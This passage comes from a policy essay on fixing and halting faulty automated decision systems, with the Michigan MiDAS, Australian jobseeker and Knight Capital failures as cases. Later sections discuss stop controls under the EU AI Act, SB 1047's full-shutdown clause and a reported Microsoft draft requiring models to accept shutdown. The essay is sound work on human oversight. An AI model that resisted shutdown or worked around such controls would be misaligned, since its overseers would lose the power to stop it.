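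The second rejection was circular because the department used its own unlawful cancellation as the reason for not repairing it. The department already had the information it needed to see the error. Its reply about review was a crude version of the finality principle, and it had at least two possible answers. The department might have treated the cancellation as void under Bhardwaj or, if section 495A of the Migration Act covered it, certified a fault under section 495B.

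In its response, the department describes the visa as "ceasing" and does not mention a decision to cancel it. If that is right, the department may only need to correct a false record, because there was no decision to replace, and Mr D arguably held his visa all along. A new visa is a weaker remedy because it usually runs only from the day it is granted, which can leave a gap in lawful status. Officials should work out whether they are replacing a decision or correcting a record before telling anyone to apply again.

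The six recommendations do not expressly include a search for other people whose tribunal results the department had recorded in the same incomplete way. Better data entry would protect future applicants, but it wouldn't help identify anyone who had already lost a visa.

### Freezing the consequences

An agency can freeze a debt by stopping collection. Suspending the cancellation of a benefit or visa is harder, because the agency has to temporarily restore the payment or permission to someone who may turn out not to qualify.

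A statute can make the freeze automatic when the person asks for a correction, or let an official decide. If it is automatic, some people will ask for a correction only to delay paying a debt they owe. But late payment usually costs an agency little, while a family without wages may fall behind on rent within weeks. An automatic freeze therefore seems the better default for decisions that take money or cut off income. If the agency restores payments provisionally, the statute should specify whether a person who loses must repay them. Otherwise, those who most need the money may be afraid to accept it.

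### Who decides again, and on whose initiative

An officer who already knows the file can correct an obvious mistake in minutes, while a new officer takes longer but has no earlier refusal to defend. A workable rule would let any authorised officer fix an error that can be proved from the file alone, such as a payslip with someone else's date of birth. Cases that need judgement would go to an officer who has not worked on them before and does not run the program.

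An agency that reopens cases only on request spends its time on decisions people dispute, but it misses everyone who stays silent. Reviewing cases on its own initiative can reach those people, but it also allows the agency to disturb a result someone was happy with.

Time limits should reflect that difference. The Michigan Legislature's *MI HB4982*, a bill on unemployment benefits introduced in 2015, let the state agency review a determination on its own motion only within 30 days of notifying the person. A short limit protects someone who has received a benefit and spent it, but it is poorly suited to correcting mistakes in a person's favour, because an agency may take a year or more to notice a software fault. A drafter could set a limit for adverse changes and none for favourable ones. The agency also needs a deadline for acting once it knows about an error, which might have spared Mr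 D most of his two months.

### The date of effect

A correction can take effect from the date of the original decision or the date of the new one. If the original was wrong when the program made it, backdating a favourable correction puts the person in the position they should have been in. A forward-looking correction is cheaper and simpler, but it leaves the person to bear the loss from the agency's mistake, which grows the longer the agency takes to correct it.

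If the facts changed after the original decision, the new decision should normally take effect from the date of the change. For example, a woman who lost her job in June is not entitled to a higher payment for May.

Adverse corrections, by contrast, should usually take effect only from the date they are made, except when the person lied or hid something important. Ben, the carer whose claim a faulty program granted, has probably spent the money. If an official withdraws the allowance from today, Ben loses only future payments, but if the official backdates the withdrawal, Ben owes a debt for following the agency's own decision.

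Backdating also requires the old rules. Suppose an income limit rises from A$1,000 to A$1,100 a fortnight on 1 July. An officer who remakes a May decision in August has to apply the A$1,000 limit, but a program that holds only the current rules will apply the A$1,100 limit. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to build systems that can run earlier versions of their rules, and to have a trained officer ready to decide manually when the system can't.

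Backdating a corrected decision cannot restore every loss. Backdating Mr D's visa would not have recovered the two months' pay he lost. He needed compensation for that, through a federal scheme for losses caused by defective administration. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked whether the department had considered the scheme, the department replied that Mr D had not applied and that its website had information about the scheme. The Ombudsman thought an agency should tell a person about the scheme directly when it knows its own error caused them hardship.

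### Notice, linked records and further review

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide, a statement of reasons typically covers the decision, the findings of fact and the evidence for them, why the agency preferred this result, its legal authority, and how to challenge the decision. A notice of reversal also needs to state what was wrong with the old decision, the date from which the new one applies, which records the agency has corrected, and how to claim for any remaining loss. Mr D could have shown such a notice to his employer, whereas the message that his status had been corrected didn't explain that he had done nothing wrong.

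The agency should correct the source record before anything that depends on it, or the program may read the bad entry again and repeat the decision. The agency then has to tell everyone who acted on the old result, such as a debt collector or another department. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends an audit trail that users can't alter, which would also help an agency trace where a result went.

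The new decision should itself be open to merits review. Otherwise, an agency could respond to a complaint with a slightly better decision, or a worse one, and the person could not challenge it. Allowing review would not let a case continue indefinitely, because ordinary time limits already prevent that. If the agency replaces a decision while a review is under way, the statute should carry the person's application over to the new decision, so that a small concession doesn't force them to apply again.

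### Michigan's MiDAS

These steps become much harder when an agency has to apply them to tens of thousands of people. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud. Michigan Public (2017), a radio network, reported that the system also looked for fraud in the previous six years.

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained how MiDAS came to accuse claimants of fraud. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers paid and what claimants had reported, and sent a questionnaire when it found one. Failure to reply within 10 days online or 14 by post led to a finding of intentional fraud. The program had no way to assess intent, and certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the claimant indicated that any mistake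 was unintentional.

MiDAS then issued notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent another demand. If the claimant still didn't pay, it arranged to intercept their tax refunds. The agency could then take money from the claimant's wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, faced a demand for US$7,095 in benefits and US$28,380 in penalties.

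The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later re-examined the old ones. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
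| Begun by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had cleared 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93% applied to cases the computer had handled alone.

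The Michigan Talent Investment Agency found that in most reversed cases the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so even the final figures don't mean that 85% of these people owed nothing. If Cahoo was overpaid but had not intended fraud, a correct new decision would have cancelled the US$28,380 penalty and left the US$7,095 debt. The officer in such a case has to decide separately whether there was an overpayment and whether there was fraud.

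Other accusations came from the averaging method behind Robodebt. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in an interim review of cases with some staff involvement, 72% of reversals involved wages that the agency had spread over a whole quarter. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. This was fair, because the agency had made the accusation and should have had to prove it. It also means that some reversals show a lack of proof, not that the person was innocent.

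Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, but a 44% reversal rate is still very high. Staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the program, so they could make the same mistakes. The gap between 44% and 85% doesn't measure the benefit of human involvement, since the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

There is a strong case for agencies to start reviews on their own initiative. People had resolved only 4,955 cases from this period through appeals, while the agency's review reversed about 44,000, a total reported by the broadcaster WXYZ. Many people had not learned of the accusation in time to appeal. Teddy Broe's letters went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended, and the agency at first rejected his appeal as too late.

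### Collection that nobody could stop

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded US$19,910 from Grant Bauserman. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before anyone had properly considered the protest. In September it declared its earlier findings "null and void" and later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

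The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the head of the overpayment collection unit had no power to stop collection. When callers asked the unit about an appeal, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy didn't allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. For a freeze to work, an agency has to give the collection team authority to pause collection, or connect the appeals and collection systems so that a protest pauses it automatically.

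In a 2017 federal settlement, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to keep delaying collection while an appeal against a fraud finding was pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). But in 2022 other claimants sued the agency for demanding repayment of pandemic-era benefits before it had determined whether they had protested or appealed in time. The agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) reports that the case ended in a US$55 million settlement affecting more than 23,000 workers. The agency must now wait to collect until a person has exhausted their rights to protest or appeal and has had a chance to request a waiver, for example because of hardship or clerical error.

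Michigan also changed its law. A 2016 Act, which began as the 2015 bill with the 30-day limit, prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* describes the original proposal as banning sanctions unless a human at the agency had examined evidence of a wilful or intentional violation. The proposal was stricter than requiring human sign-off, because the human had to examine evidence of intent, which the program couldn't assess.

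### Refunds, damages and who was left out

By August 2017 the agency was refunding US$20.8 million. In the interim review, it owed a refund in only 13% of reversed cases. In many of the others, it had never collected the penalty. Where no refund was due, reversal meant cancelling the demand and correcting the record, which still mattered because a false fraud finding can harm someone who never pays.

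*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost homes to foreclosure, had cars repossessed or went bankrupt, and who were still failing credit checks years later. Refunding the seized money wouldn't undo any of this. Michigan also dropped criminal charges against 186 people in 2017, according to WXYZ. Cahoo's bankruptcy shows how a finding can affect an agency's other actions. In January 2017 the unemployment agency went to court to stop her from discharging the debt, and about a month later it issued a new determination in her case.

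The courts had to decide whether people could claim for these wider losses. In the 2022 Bauserman ruling, the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under the state constitution. They cannot sue if the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or if another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied to Bauserman's claim, even though the agency had returned his money. Justice Viviano, dissenting, argued that only the legislature could create a right to damages.

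Claims against individual officials were harder to win. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. These plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the agency took any money, and no earlier case clearly established that this procedure was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

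The state settled Bauserman's class action for US$20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,200 people shared the money, and their lawyer told Bridge Michigan, a news site, that all would receive more than they had lost. Many more people had fraud findings reversed. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), the class was small partly because a 2019 ruling on time limits restricted it to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. Someone who lost a tax refund a day earlier because of the same fault could still get the money back but had no share in the settlement.

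The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023) sets out the payment arrangements. The lawyers and the agency compiled a list of class members with each person's economic losses already calculated. People who accepted the figure didn't have to prove their losses, and those who disagreed could appeal. People had to apply to a separate hardship fund for wider harm.

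The list was a good idea, but people on it still had to submit a registration form by 5 April 2023 and a claim form by 14 April. An agency that knows whom it harmed and by how much should pay that amount without waiting for a form. Requiring an application makes more sense for hardship claims, since the agency can't know from its own records who lost a home.

### One fault and 10,000 decisions

An officer correcting one decision can read the file, call the person and weigh the evidence. An agency correcting a batch of decisions has to decide how much of this work each case needs, and the delay itself harms the people waiting.

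Suppose a faulty update causes a program to issue 10,000 debts averaging A$600. The agency freezes all of them and checks 200 at random. It finds that 170 are wrong and 30 are genuine, which suggests that about 8,500 of the 10,000 are wrong. (With a sample of this size, the true number is probably between 8,000 and 9,000.)

People resolved roughly 7% of Michigan's cases through appeals. If the agency waits for people to complain and 7% do, it will correct at most 700 debts and leave at least 7,800 wrong ones in place.

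If officers review every case, and each review takes 90 minutes and costs A$120, the total cost is A$1.2 million. Twenty officers who each finish five cases a day will need 100 working days.

If the agency waives all 10,000 debts, it gives up about 1,500 genuine ones worth A$900,000. That is less than the cost of the review, and everyone gets an answer at once. The waiver is cheaper as long as the average debt is below A$800, which is the A$120 cost of a review divided by the 15% of debts that are genuine. The real threshold is somewhat higher, because agencies never collect every genuine debt. If the debts averaged A$3,000, the genuine ones would be worth A$4.5 million, and a review would probably recover more than it cost.

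A compromise is to run the corrected program over all 10,000 cases, accept every result that clears the person, and send the rest to officers. If the program clears 7,000, the officers can finish the other 3,000 in 30 working days. This works when the code was wrong, but not when data is missing or false. Michigan, for example, couldn't have recalculated weekly earnings from quarterly totals, no matter how good its new software was.

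The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide includes the same range of options, from suspending decisions and remaking them individually to large-scale waivers, and tells agencies to plan for them before a system starts. That planning should cover legal powers, because a power that requires an official to be satisfied about "the decision" may not allow one official to replace 10,000 decisions at once. The statute should therefore expressly allow favourable corrections for a whole class. People facing adverse corrections still need individual notice and a chance to respond.

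The agency also needs current addresses. When Michigan reconsidered the case of Kristen Mendyk, another of the plaintiffs, it mailed the new determination in October 2016, and the letter came back as undeliverable. The state had already taken US$5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. For people it can't reach, an agency can at least cancel the debt, correct its records and hold any refund until they claim it, with no deadline.

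## Stopping or suspending the whole system

Michigan's program made automatic fraud findings for almost two years before the agency switched that function off, and the agency then had to re-examine more than 62,000 cases. Stopping a faulty system early leaves fewer decisions to correct. But the employee who first notices the fault may not have the authority to stop the system, and it may take months for the news to reach an official who does.

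The operator's staff can act fastest because they control the software. Trading rules already require financial firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and the EU AI Act will require operators to suspend some systems that present a risk.

Regulators and courts can act against an operator that refuses to stop. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can temporarily or permanently ban the processing of personal data, which halts any system that depends on the data. In 2020, after civil society groups sued, a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for flagging possible benefit fraud, breached the right to private life. The government stopped using the system.

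An affected person can almost never stop a system directly. The right to human intervention reopens only that person's case. A loan applicant rejected because of bad records could have her application reconsidered while the lender kept using the program and the same records to reject other people. To stop the program, she would have to persuade the lender, a regulator or a court.

### The stop control in the EU AI Act

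Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of high-risk systems, which include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official text that includes the amendments of July 2026, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

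- decide not to use it in a particular situation
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The provider has to make these things possible only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build the controls into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the operator to put in place. A written procedure for disconnecting the software could therefore be enough if it works.

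When an officer in a public agency clicks "reverse", the record on the screen may change while the original decision remains legally in force. The agency therefore still needs a power in its own statute to substitute a new decision.

Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. For a robot arm, it might mean stopping without dropping the load. For a program that pays and cancels benefits, the safe state is one in which payments continue and cancellations stop, because cutting the power would leave everyone unpaid. An operator has to work this out for each function in advance, since the employee at the controls won't have time during an emergency.

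### The operator's duty to suspend

The stop control in Article 14 would achieve little if nobody had to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the operator has reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the regulator.

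An operator that suspects a risk must suspend the system, even without proof of harm or a regulator's order. But the Act takes its definition of risk from EU product safety law, under which the danger must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A recruitment tool that occasionally misreads a CV probably wouldn't meet that test, but one that consistently rejects disabled applicants should.

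The duty to suspend in Article 26 covers risks that arise when the operator follows the instructions, so it doesn't clearly apply if the operator was misusing the system, though the misuse would itself breach the article. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring obligation by following their sector's governance rules, which leaves some doubt about how the duty to suspend applies to them. Article 26 also doesn't specify who may restart a suspended system or what they must check first.

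A larger limitation is that the Act covers only AI. Its introductory text excludes programs that only carry out human-written rules, so the Act probably doesn't cover Robodebt's averaging or Australia's aged care algorithm. A stopping power for automated decisions in general would need a broader definition than the Act's definition of an AI system.

### What EU regulators can do

The European Commission's *Article 79* requires a regulator to evaluate whether an AI system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the regulator finds a breach, it must require the responsible company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't take adequate action, the regulator must provisionally prohibit or restrict the system's supply, or withdraw or recall the system.

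Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while recall aims to take it out of service where customers already use it. A regulator that only withdraws a faulty benefits program leaves it running in every agency that has bought it, so people whose payments are at risk need a recall.

Regulators can also act without finding that a system is badly designed. SpringLex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024) reproduces a provision that lets regulators require measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, regulators can restrict a system or have it recalled if its provider doesn't correct paperwork failures, such as a missing registration.

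The July 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for some providers. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these include most companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and companies whose systems form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Office can order corrective action and impose daily penalties on companies that don't comply. It must send a company its preliminary findings before it formally finds non-compliance, so this route isn't suited to faults that must be stopped within hours.

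The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* describes complaints from individuals as essential to enforcement. The AI Office may use its powers after receiving a complaint but doesn't have to. The Office must answer within four months when a national regulator refers a suspected breach, but the new provisions set no deadline for answering an individual.

### When the high-risk rules apply

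Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A separate proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR is still under negotiation.

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
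| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant design change |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a design change |

The exemption for older systems could last a long time. If a company starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, an employer can keep using it without either article applying. The exemption also covers copies sold later because, according to EUR-Lex, it depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market.

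Regulators' general enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026, but a regulator can't find that a system breaches Article 14 until the high-risk requirements start. Operators preparing for 2027 can check the amended wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes.

### Trading rules as a model

Financial firms have worked with detailed stopping rules for much longer, because a faulty trading program can lose a lot of money before anyone can react. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists the provision as applicable since 3 January 2018, with no known changes.

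Several duties make this power usable. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling everyone's. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be in constant contact with someone who does. They also need enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms. A firm that buys its software from a supplier remains fully responsible for it.

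Once a year, the firm must test that its systems and controls, including the kill function, work under unusual pressure. The tests use twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. An agency could quite easily run a similar test by checking whether it can halt its program on the busiest day of the year.

*Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, lets firms combine switches and procedures to suit their systems, so they don't need a single button. But one decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, immediately. This is a better test than whether a button exists, because an employee who needs several managers' approval before pressing a button can't stop the system quickly.

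Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't undo completed trades, which raises separate questions about mistaken payments. It also may not stop the algorithm from sending more orders a moment later. The EU standard addresses this by also requiring firms to be able to switch off an algorithm when market conditions make it necessary. In February, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing to help national regulators supervise algorithmic trading more consistently. The briefing also touches on the use of AI.

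The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, relies more on automatic limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in 2010 for brokers with direct access to the markets. It requires them to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. A good automatic limit can act before anyone notices a problem, but it protects only against the kinds of failure it was designed to detect.

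### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was the first company to face enforcement under the rule, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight made stock trades that nobody wanted. The timeline comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

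| Date or time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. |
| 2005 | Knight moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest it. |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installed new software on seven of eight servers. Nobody checked the work. |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. |
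| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened. Orders meant for the new software activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept placing trades for orders that were already complete. |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg there too. |

The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades involving over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about US$3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about US$3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in another 74. It lost more than US$460 million, or an average of around US$10 million for each minute the program ran. The trades moved the prices of dozens of stocks, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

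Knight's senior staff could see something was wrong as a huge position built up in an account with a US$2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the program sending the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because it had them for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it malfunctioned, and its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, they tried to repair the system while it was live and were mistaken about the cause of the fault. Disconnecting it first would have lost Knight some business, but it would have given staff time to discover that the eighth server was missing software. The US$12 million that Knight agreed to pay to settle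 the case, as recorded in NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, was small compared with its loss.

### Shutdown rules in the United States, and Microsoft's draft code

Outside finance, American lawmakers have proposed clearer shutdown duties than they have enacted. Montana's Right to Compute Act, in force since 2025, has a section on critical infrastructure controlled wholly or partly by an AI system. The bill as introduced would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted section instead requires operators to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must take account of recognised standards, and a plan made under federal requirements is enough. A sensible policy would cover shutdown, but the section doesn't expressly require it.

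California's Senate Bill 1047 had a much stronger clause for developers of the largest AI models, broadly those that cost over US$100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

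Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The clause covered only copies under the developer's control, which was realistic because a company can't switch off a model that someone else has downloaded and runs on their own computers. However, this left the clause with no protection against those copies. The requirement to write down the conditions in advance is worth keeping in any new law, since Knight's engineers lacked that guidance.

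White House memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of high-impact AI, such as testing, monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they were to discontinue any high-impact use that didn't meet the practices. This rule is useful because non-compliance is itself a reason to stop, so nobody has to wait for evidence of harm. But each agency judges its own compliance, and its chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use, for example if following it would create greater risks overall.

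Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for the models themselves. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Outsiders can't enforce this company policy. It also leaves the operator to decide which employee may order a shutdown and when, which Knight had not done.

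### The law changed and the software didn't

Everyone in the room could see that Knight's program was failing, but an Australian program for penalising jobseekers failed for almost a year and a half before anyone raised the problem. Its operator then took months to decide to stop it.

The Targeted Compliance Framework sets penalties for people on income support who miss required tasks such as job searches and appointments. After repeated failures, a person could lose four weeks' support and have to apply again. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that an official at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure, and the computer immediately cancelled the payment.

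Until April 2022 the automatic cancellations followed the law, which said that the department "must" cancel or reduce the payment if there was no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for instance when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. Nobody changed the software or the procedures, and the computer went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure.

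The employment department had promoted the amendment as a way to support existing practice. Its policy team assumed its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked for details, calling a discussion "critically important", but it accepted the department's assurance that nothing would need to change. Routine quality checks didn't catch the error because the checkers shared the assumption.

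Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. By then, 964 people had lost payments this way. The Ombudsman criticised the delay, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

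The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But by March 2024 the department had enough information to act, and it left jobseekers to bear the consequences of its uncertainty.

The sums involved make the delay hard to defend. The 964 cancellations averaged about 36 a month. At the rates in the Ombudsman's report, four weeks of JobSeeker Payment, the main benefit, was worth roughly A$1,430 to A$1,670 for most people. An early pause would have cost the government about A$50,000 to A$60,000 a month in payments, even if its lawyers had eventually approved every cancellation. People might also have taken their obligations less seriously during a pause, but the department could still have used lesser penalties.

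The pause also didn't cover cancellations under a different section of the Act, and another 45 people automatically lost payments under that section after 4 July for not reconnecting with employment services within four weeks. The department paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024, and in March 2025 it also paused payment reductions and some other penalties. It didn't publicly announce the July pause at the time or brief the Ombudsman until late November, so people who had already lost money had little reason to suspect that they could challenge the loss.

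### Choosing the trigger

A fixed limit that stops the system automatically suits sudden failures. If Knight Capital had linked its US$2 million account limit to its order system, the program would have stopped soon after the market opened. A benefits agency could halt cancellations automatically if they reached three times the normal daily number, or if reviewers overturned more than a set share of them.

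No such limit would have caught the jobseeker error, because 36 cancellations a month looked normal. The statute or policy also needs a trigger for doubts about legality. It could require suspension when the operator receives credible advice that a category of adverse decisions may be unlawful, unless a senior official records reasons for continuing.

How much doubt should justify a pause depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that continuing unlawful cancellations does four times as much harm as wrongly pausing lawful ones, because A$1,500 matters far more to someone with no other income than to the government. Pausing is then better whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. (At 20%, a one-in-five chance of the larger harm equals a four-in-five chance of the smaller one.) Someone has to judge how to weigh the two harms, and it is better to do so beforehand than to leave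 it to a department that a pause would embarrass.

Stopping a system that people rely on can do more harm than leaving it running. A program that dispatches ambulances may make serious mistakes and still be much safer than no dispatching at all. The operator should then stop it only if a tested alternative is ready or the fault would do more harm than the gap in service.

### Who may act alone

One trained person on duty should be able to suspend a system without asking permission. An unnecessary stop usually causes a few hours of delay, and a senior official can quickly restart the system. If several managers have to agree, nobody can suspend the system while one of them is asleep or on a plane.

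The person who decides whether to stop the system shouldn't be the one repairing the fault, because whoever is repairing it will nearly always believe a fix is a few minutes away. The EU's trading standard is a good precedent because it keeps the kill function within constant reach of compliance staff. The rules should also protect anyone who stops a system in good faith, since an employee who expects to be blamed for a false alarm will wait until they are certain. Testing should establish whether people notice faults in time.

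An operator that rents its software needs the same power in its contract. Otherwise, its duty officer may only be able to open a support ticket with the supplier.

### Stopping part of a system

A partial stop often prevents most of the harm with much less disruption. Suppose a program decides 2,000 claims a day for emergency payments, approving 1,700 and refusing 300, and the agency discovers that many of the refusals are wrong. If an officer can decide five claims a day, the agency would need 400 officers to replace the whole program but only 60 to take over the refusals. The 1,700 people whose claims the program approves would still get their money that day.

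Stopping only the refusals works when the fault makes the program too strict. If the program might also be approving claims that endanger someone else, such as an unsafe carer's application to look after a child, the approvals have to stop as well.

After a partial stop, the same harm can continue through another function, as it did for the 45 jobseekers. The operator needs a list of every function that can produce the harmful result, including letters, debt collection and data sent to other agencies. An official who orders a pause should check the next day's results to see whether the harm has stopped.

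### Cases in progress and the manual fallback

When a program stops, some people will be waiting for a decision, and others will have one that hasn't taken effect. The agency should hold back adverse decisions that haven't taken effect and keep existing payments going. It should preserve everyone's application date, so that a woman who claimed on Monday doesn't lose a week's benefit because the program stopped on Tuesday. It should also pause any deadlines for replying to the program's letters until it has told people what to do.

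For new cases, a manual fallback needs trained officers, paper or offline forms, access to the records, and legal authority to decide without the program. Few agencies could decide as many cases by hand as a computer can, so they need to put people who have no income or are in danger first. A small number of officers should decide real cases by hand throughout the year, because an agency that automates everything will eventually have no staff who know how to do it.

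If the Australian government had switched off the aged care algorithm as soon as the Senate demanded its abolition, with no other lawful way to set funding levels, frail people would have received no new funding. Demanding an immediate shutdown can do harm even when critics are right about a system's faults, so a fallback has to be in place before the system is stopped.

### Who may restart the system

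Restarting deserves more caution than stopping, and a second person should approve it. The EU AI Act similarly requires two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification match before the operator acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The approver shouldn't belong to the team that built or repaired the system, since that team has the strongest reasons to believe it works.

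The jobseeker system shows why a repair needs its own tests. In 2023 the department fixed two software errors that had kept people in the penalty stage for too long. Those fixes caused a third error, which applied 99 wrong penalties to 73 people before the department fixed it. Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when leftover test data cost it nearly US$7.5 million. It corrected that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send out bad orders.

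Before a restart, the operator should run the repaired program on the cases that went wrong and on a sample of ordinary ones, and compare the results with decisions made by hand. It can then restart one office or one type of case at a time. In the jobseeker case, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that cancellations not resume until the department's Secretary was satisfied that the errors were fixed and that its policies, processes and systems would comply with the law. The department accepted the recommendation, and the pauses were still in place when the Ombudsman's report came out in August 2025.

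A regulator or court that orders a stop should also have to approve the restart, or set conditions for it that the operator can show it has met. Every suspension needs a review date. Without one, an agency could leave a useful service off for years because nobody wants to authorize the restart.

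## When an AI agent moves money

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself. Shutting an agent down prevents further payments, but neither shutting it down nor overriding its decision to pay recovers money already sent. Michigan's unemployment agency could refund wrongful penalties because it had collected them itself. When an agent pays a shop that its user never wanted to deal with, the shop has the money, may already have sent the goods, and has probably done nothing wrong.

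Payment law protects the shop deliberately. Sellers hand over goods because they can rely on the money they receive, and they would wait longer or charge more if any buyer could take it back by blaming their software. The payer instead gets a series of chances to intervene, which mostly get weaker with time:

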